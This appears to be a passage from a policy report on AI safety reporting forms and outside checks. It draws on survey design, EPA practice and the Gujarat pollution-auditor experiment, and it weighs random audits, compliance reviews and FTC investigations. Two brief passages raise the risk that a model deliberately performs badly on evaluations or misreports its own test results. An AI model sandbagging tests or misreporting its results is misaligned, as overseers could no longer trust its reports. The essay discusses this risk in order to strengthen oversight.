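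Hiding follow-up questions until someone answers "yes" can also teach people to answer "no". Grouping the yes-or-no questions would do little to prevent this among reporting staff who already know what a "yes" leads to. Making a "no" take about as much effort as a "yes" might work better. For example, a developer could write two lines about every event its staff considered reporting, whether or not they decided it qualified. Staff would then save less work by classifying a borderline event as harmless, and the regulator could see which events they had ruled out. However, the developer would have to write more, and officials might miss a serious event among dozens of trivial ones.

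### A brief first report, with details later

If an incident report form requires staff to state the cause within three days, they may have to guess, but if they wait until they know the cause, they may file the report late or never.

New York's 72-hour deadline gives developers enough time to establish that an incident took place, but often not why. A regulator can allow for this by asking first for what the developer already knows (when the incident happened, which model was involved, who has been harmed and whether the danger is over) and for the cause later. The EU code takes roughly this approach, with a first report, regular updates and a final report.

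People may go on believing a developer's first account of an incident after it has been corrected. If a developer blames an outside attacker on Monday and discovers on Friday that its own model was responsible, many people will have read only Monday's version. Lawyers may also make the first account so vague that it is useless, because they worry that a later one will contradict it. A form could let staff mark each answer "confirmed", "estimated" or "not yet known". It should keep earlier answers visible, because a regulator can learn something from how a developer's account changes.

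Staged reporting also does nothing for incidents that developers don't have to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack on Hugging Face but, according to California officials, did not have to report it in California.

### Trying out the form on the people who will use it

People who write forms know what they meant by each question, so they can easily miss ambiguity. GAO found a different problem when it tested a survey of state officials for its study of the Toxics Release Inventory. In phone tests with officials from five states, it learned that some of the people on EPA's contact list didn't know enough to answer every section. Before sending the survey, GAO therefore asked each state who knew most about each subject. Ten states named two or more people for a single section.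 All 50 states and the District of Columbia eventually responded.

In the Slovenian businesses that Bavdaž studied, misunderstandings arose when employees relied on a colleague's paraphrase of a question. An AI developer could have the same problem if a form reaches only its policy team. The OECD's pilot form came with a blank Word copy that companies could circulate internally, which is a simple way to let their evaluators read the actual question.

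The OECD tested its revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries, including model developers, application developers and users. A pilot like this can reveal confusing questions, but the organisations that volunteer are probably more cooperative than average. Companies may also call a question unclear because they would rather not answer it.

A regulator could test the form by giving staff at several developers the same fictional incident and asking them to fill it in. If half of them classify the incident as reportable and half do not, the wording needs work. Interviewers found widespread confusion among employers in a similar way, by describing an injury like the warehouse worker's. Staff would have nothing to hide about a fictional incident, so the exercise would help to separate confusion from concealment.

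### When AI systems write the reports

A developer can have its own models draft a system card, then adapt it for regulators in the EU, California and New York in minutes. This removes much of the tedious work that people blame for errors. It may also make developers less tempted to answer "no" to avoid paperwork, because a "yes" no longer requires an afternoon of writing, though they would still be tempted to hide embarrassing incidents.

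Someone still has to check the draft. Consider an employee who writes a summary with 40 factual claims, 5% of which are wrong, and an AI system that produces 200 claims with only 2% wrong. The AI system is more accurate claim by claim, but its draft contains four errors and the employee's contains two. A reviewer with two hours, who needs three minutes to trace each claim to the records, can check 40 claims. That covers the employee's whole summary but only a fifth of the AI draft, so about three of its four errors would remain even if the reviewer caught every error in the claims checked. (All the rates are fictional.)

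The developer could avoid this by asking the AI system for 40 claims instead of 200. But staff have less reason to be brief than they did when writing took days, and a long report may look more thorough to customers and regulators.

AI drafting also makes some errors harder to spot. A tired employee tends to leave a blank or write an obviously inadequate answer, which alerts the reader, whereas an AI system may write a fluent paragraph about a test that nobody ran. It can also write several reports from the same mistaken note, so that comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

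An AI system could also check a report by comparing every number in it with the test logs, and flag a score that someone had copied from the wrong row. TRI-ME already checked forms before facilities submitted them, though with much simpler rules. Such a check works only if the logs are good. If nobody recorded whether the refusals were on, the system can't determine which score belongs in the report. It also needs to use the original logs, because comparing the draft with the notes behind it would only show whether the notes were copied correctly.

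Letting a model draft the account of its own tests carries a particular risk. Developers already worry that a model might deliberately perform badly in an evaluation, so they have little reason to trust its summary of the results without checking it.

Since paragraphs take little effort to write, a form can ask for fewer of them and more traceable facts. For each number, the developer could cite the log it came from and name the employee who compared the two. The reference need not be public. It would take a few seconds to add if someone had done the check, and it would give the developer's own reviewers somewhere to start.

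### Twelve questions reduced to six

It is often possible to shorten a form without losing anything that an outsider could check. Here is an invented section on biological risk:

1. Do you test your models for biological risk?
2. Describe your approach to this testing.
3. Which version of the model did you test?
4. When did you test it?
5. Which test did you use, and how many questions did it have?
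6. Were the model's refusals on or off?
7. How many questions did it answer correctly?
8. What percentage was that?
9. How many did human experts answer correctly?
10. What score requires extra safeguards under your framework?
11. Did the model reach that score?
12. What has changed since the test?

Questions 8 and 11 ask for things that the reader can work out from other answers. Question 1 is unnecessary if the developer can tick "not tested", and question 2 invites general statements that the later questions make specific. The remaining questions fit into six:

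| New question | Replaces | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and when? (Or tick "not tested" and explain why.) | 1, 3, 4 | Version 2.1, 3 March |
| Which test did you use, and how many questions did it have? | 2, 5 | Virology test, 100 questions |
| How many did the model answer correctly with its refusals on, and how many with them off? | 6, 7, 8 | 5 on, 60 off |
| How many did human experts answer correctly? | 9 | 40 |
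| What score requires extra safeguards under your framework? | 10, 11 | 50 |
| What has changed since the test, and what else does a reader need to know to interpret it? | 12, and anything useful from 2 | New tools added in May |

The new version makes omissions easier to spot. On the old form, a developer could truthfully answer "on" and "5" without mentioning the score of 60. Now it has to give both scores or say that it didn't run one of the tests. Readers can also see that 60 is above the threshold of 50, however the developer would have answered question 11.

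It loses the chance to notice when a pasted-in percentage doesn't match the number of correct answers. The electronic form could partly restore this check by calculating the percentage, showing it beside the one in the system card and asking about any difference.

The new section also has half as many questions as the old one but only about a quarter fewer boxes to fill in. The old section had 13 boxes, since question 5 needed two answers, and the new one has ten, including "not tested". Most of the time goes into finding the answers anyway. A developer with good logs might finish the new section in ten minutes. One that has tested its model only with the refusals on would have to rerun the test to replace "not tested" with a score, and would probably find the shorter form more work.

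## Whether outside checks make reports more truthful

A developer can hide a bad test score by ticking "not tested" whether a form has six questions or twelve. Someone has to check the developer's records or rerun the test to catch it. The best evidence that such checks make reports more truthful comes from Indian factories, where economists changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors but kept the same kind of audit report.

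### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting plants to file a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant in each of three seasons, measures what it releases into the air and water, and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

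Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They left about half of 473 plants under the old rules and made four changes for the others, which they picked at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed.
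- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

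Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on hiring more honest auditors. The improvement also extended well beyond the fifth of readings that the colleges remeasured, presumably because auditors didn't know which readings would be checked and no longer had to please the plant.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so accurate reports posed the greatest risk to the worst polluters.

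Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that share.

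By comparison, grouping the filter questions in household surveys raised the share of "yes" answers by about three to eight percentage points. The people and the questions differed too much for the two results to show which remedy is stronger. But Gujarat is the better guide to cases where reporters have something to lose by telling the truth, because the plants there wanted to hide violations, whereas survey respondents mostly wanted to save time.

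The evidence from Gujarat is an imperfect guide to AI because auditors wrote the reports there, whereas AI developers write their own. AI evaluators also often disagree about how to test a model, while two people can measure emissions from the same chimney with the same equipment.

### How EPA looks for suspicious figures

Remeasuring is expensive, so a regulator may first look for figures that seem wrong, as EPA does with the Toxics Release Inventory. Facilities don't have to take new measurements for the inventory and can make "reasonable estimates" if they have no suitable data, so EPA often has no exact reading to compare with the report.

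EPA searches facilities' submitted forms for unusual patterns and contacts the facilities concerned. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* lists several such patterns, including quantities that stay the same for more than two years and figures that differ significantly from those a facility gave other EPA programmes. A later version adds facilities that report to other programmes but not to the inventory, and those that reported last year but not this year.

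Most of these patterns have a close equivalent in AI reporting:

| What EPA looks for | What an AI regulator could look for | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same quantities for more than two years | The same risk estimate in four quarterly summaries, although staff have started using a new model | The new model is no more dangerous |
| Figures that differ from those in another programme | A virology score of 5 in the system card and 60 in the EU Model Report | The model had its refusals on in one test and off in the other |
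| A large change since last year | A virology score that falls from 60 to 20 | The developer removed virology papers from the training data |
| Large amounts of a volatile chemical on site, but small releases into the air | Thousands of AI agents at work inside the company, but no incidents | The agents have little access to anything important |
| A report to another programme but not to this one | An incident report to the EU but not to California | California defines incidents more narrowly |
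| A report last year but not this year | A test that appeared in the last system card but not in the new one | The test had become too easy |

A flag only gives officials a reason to ask a question. An honest developer might spend half an hour explaining why two scores differ, which is much less work than filling out another long form. Officials would find prose harder to screen than quantities such as pounds of benzene, so the form would need separate fields for the score, the model version and the test conditions.

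The flags can also work together. A dishonest developer could avoid contradictions by giving every office the same false score, but repeating that score for new models would look suspicious. A developer that invented a plausible new score for each model and gave it to every office would probably raise neither flag. Catching it would require access to the model, the records or the people who ran the test.

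### What other checks could find

In a third-party compliance review, an outside organisation checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reviewers could read internal reports, interview staff and inspect technical systems. They could discover, for example, that a model scored 60 but was released without the safeguards the developer's framework requires for scores of 50 or more.

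A compliance review would not show whether 50 was a sensible threshold. If the framework is vague, the reviewers may have to report that they can't tell whether the developer complied, but even that could be useful before a release. A reviewer of GPT-5.3-Codex might have noticed the disputed wording in OpenAI's framework in time for the company to clarify it.

Suitable reviewers are hard to find. Homewood and colleagues judge that the big accounting firms know how to review compliance but have little experience with frontier AI, while evaluation organisations such as METR have the opposite problem. They suggest the two could work together.

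Readers also need to know what the reviewer examined. If a developer announces only that "an independent firm reviewed our safety report", people may assume the firm checked the virology score even if it looked only at the security measures. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information. A developer should therefore mark each part of its report as audited or not, and state whether the auditor read a summary, inspected the original logs or repeated the test. These labels stop an audit of one section from making the others look more reliable, though they don't catch errors.

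An evaluator with access to the model could repeat the virology test with the model's refusals switched off. This could expose an invented score, or show that a developer had called the model harmless after a poor test. But a small difference between the two scores could be due to chance, so it wouldn't prove that the developer had lied. Access to the model also wouldn't reveal an incident that the developer had left out of its report. And if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, both the developer and the evaluator could get the wrong answer.

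Employees may know about a test result that a manager deleted or an incident that nobody logged. California protects some whistleblowers, but Homewood and colleagues list several reasons employees might still keep quiet, even when a reviewer asks them directly. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Many may also profit if the company's value rises. Private interviews, anonymous reporting, and a clear explanation of what the agreements allow could help. Whistleblowers are less useful against ordinary mistakes, because someone has to notice a wrong number before reporting it.

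A company can also name a senior officer who is accountable for the report. In American public companies, the chief executive and the finance chief must already personally certify the accounts. An officer who has to sign the report may give the evaluation team another day to check its figures, and will find it harder to blame an unnamed employee for a missing score. But the officer relies on what others report, and signing is not itself a way to find errors or omissions.

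Regulators can demand documents that a company would not volunteer. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

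Investigators can use internal documents and testimony to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. They could find that a developer advertised its model as harmless two days after its team recorded the score of 60. But the FTC looks for practices that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and an error in a confidential state filing may do neither. Investigators also can't recover a result that nobody recorded, and they usually begin work after the public has relied on the report.

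An investigation is a heavy burden for a company. Anthropic has warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Other companies may check their reports more carefully to avoid being investigated, though some might write less down.

### A long form without checks and a short form with them

Suppose a regulator can choose between a 200-question form that nobody checks and a 30-question form on which an auditor thoroughly checks six answers. The auditor picks the six at random after the developer submits the form, then compares each answer with the original logs or repeats the test behind it.

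For the comparison, assume that:

- each answer takes the developer half an hour
- each check takes eight hours of the developer's time and 20 hours of the auditor's
- honest mistakes affect 5% of answers on either form
- a check always reveals a wrong answer, and nobody discovers one in any other way.

| | Long form, no checks | Short form, six random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's time | 100 hours | 63 hours |
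| Auditor's time | None | 120 hours |
| Honest mistakes, on average | 10 | 1.5 |
| Chance of catching one false answer | 0% | 20% |
| Chance of catching at least one of three false answers | 0% | 50% |

The short form takes less of the developer's time but more work overall. It has fewer mistakes mainly because it has fewer answers. The six checks would find only 0.3 honest mistakes on average, so the main benefit, as in Gujarat, would have to come from developers taking more care because any answer might be checked.

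If a developer gives the same false answer in four quarterly reports and the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time, the chance of catching it rises from 20% to 59%. If being caught would cost $51 million, as in the earlier example, the expected cost of giving the false answer in even one report is about $10 million.

A regulator could also check random answers on the long form. But checking 20% of them, or 40 answers, would take 800 hours of the auditor's time and 320 of the developer's. So the strongest argument for a short form may be that an auditor would have time to check it.

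The auditor could check a larger share of the answers that matter most. If five of the 30 concern dangerous abilities, the auditor could check two of those and four of the other 25. A false answer about a dangerous ability, such as a virology score, would then have a 40% chance of being caught, and any other false answer would have a 16% chance. The auditor should still choose at random within each group, because a developer that knows which answers won't be checked can falsify those.

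These odds are optimistic because they assume that a thorough check reveals every false answer. If it reveals only 70% of them, the chance of catching a single one falls from 20% to 14%. The short form also omits 170 questions, one of which might have revealed a serious risk. The regulator could add two of the omitted questions each quarter without announcing which, so that developers would have a reason to keep records on those topics too.

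### Cost, secrecy and auditors who need their clients

Outside checks can increase the burden if a regulator adds them to every existing report. The three employees who understand the virology test would have to answer the auditor's questions as well as everyone else's. Homewood and colleagues also point out that some costs of a review are the same whatever its scope, so reviews are relatively expensive for small companies. A regulator could limit thorough checks to large developers and drop some routine questions in exchange.

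At least one developer supports mandatory audits despite their cost. OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new audit system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300. They call these estimates tentative, and nobody has comparable figures for AI.

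Outsiders could leak a model's weights or a list of dangerous virology questions. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that auditors could read documents in a secure room while the company logs which files they open. Checking six answers at random also exposes less than reviewing everything. The auditor could publicly confirm that the score was correct without publishing the questions.

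The more serious problem is that auditors may go easy on companies that pay them. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will share the main weakness of Gujarat's old system.

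The risk of losing their reputation or certification has not always kept auditors honest. Defenders of the usual system reply that auditors need a good reputation, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the risk to its reputation did not stop the firm from approving them. Gujarat's auditors also filed false reports, even though they could lose their certification for it.

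States are starting to build the institutions needed for more independent auditing. Illinois now requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, and California has created a registry of AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition. A state could assign auditors at random from such a registry and pay them from a fund that developers support. But few organisations are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and each would need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complicated industries.

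Independent auditors can still be careless, so someone has to check their work too. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose company sells AI assurance services, asks who audits the AI auditors. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked the auditors' work and were not allowed to compete for audits of the same plants. For AI, a government institute could repeat a random fifth of the auditors' tests and pay auditors a bonus for accurate results.

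Krywko argues in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a bigger problem for checking whether a test is a good measure than for checking whether its result was reported accurately. An auditor can confirm from the logs that a model scored 60, and that the developer reported that score, without knowing whether 100 multiple-choice questions are a good way to measure the danger.
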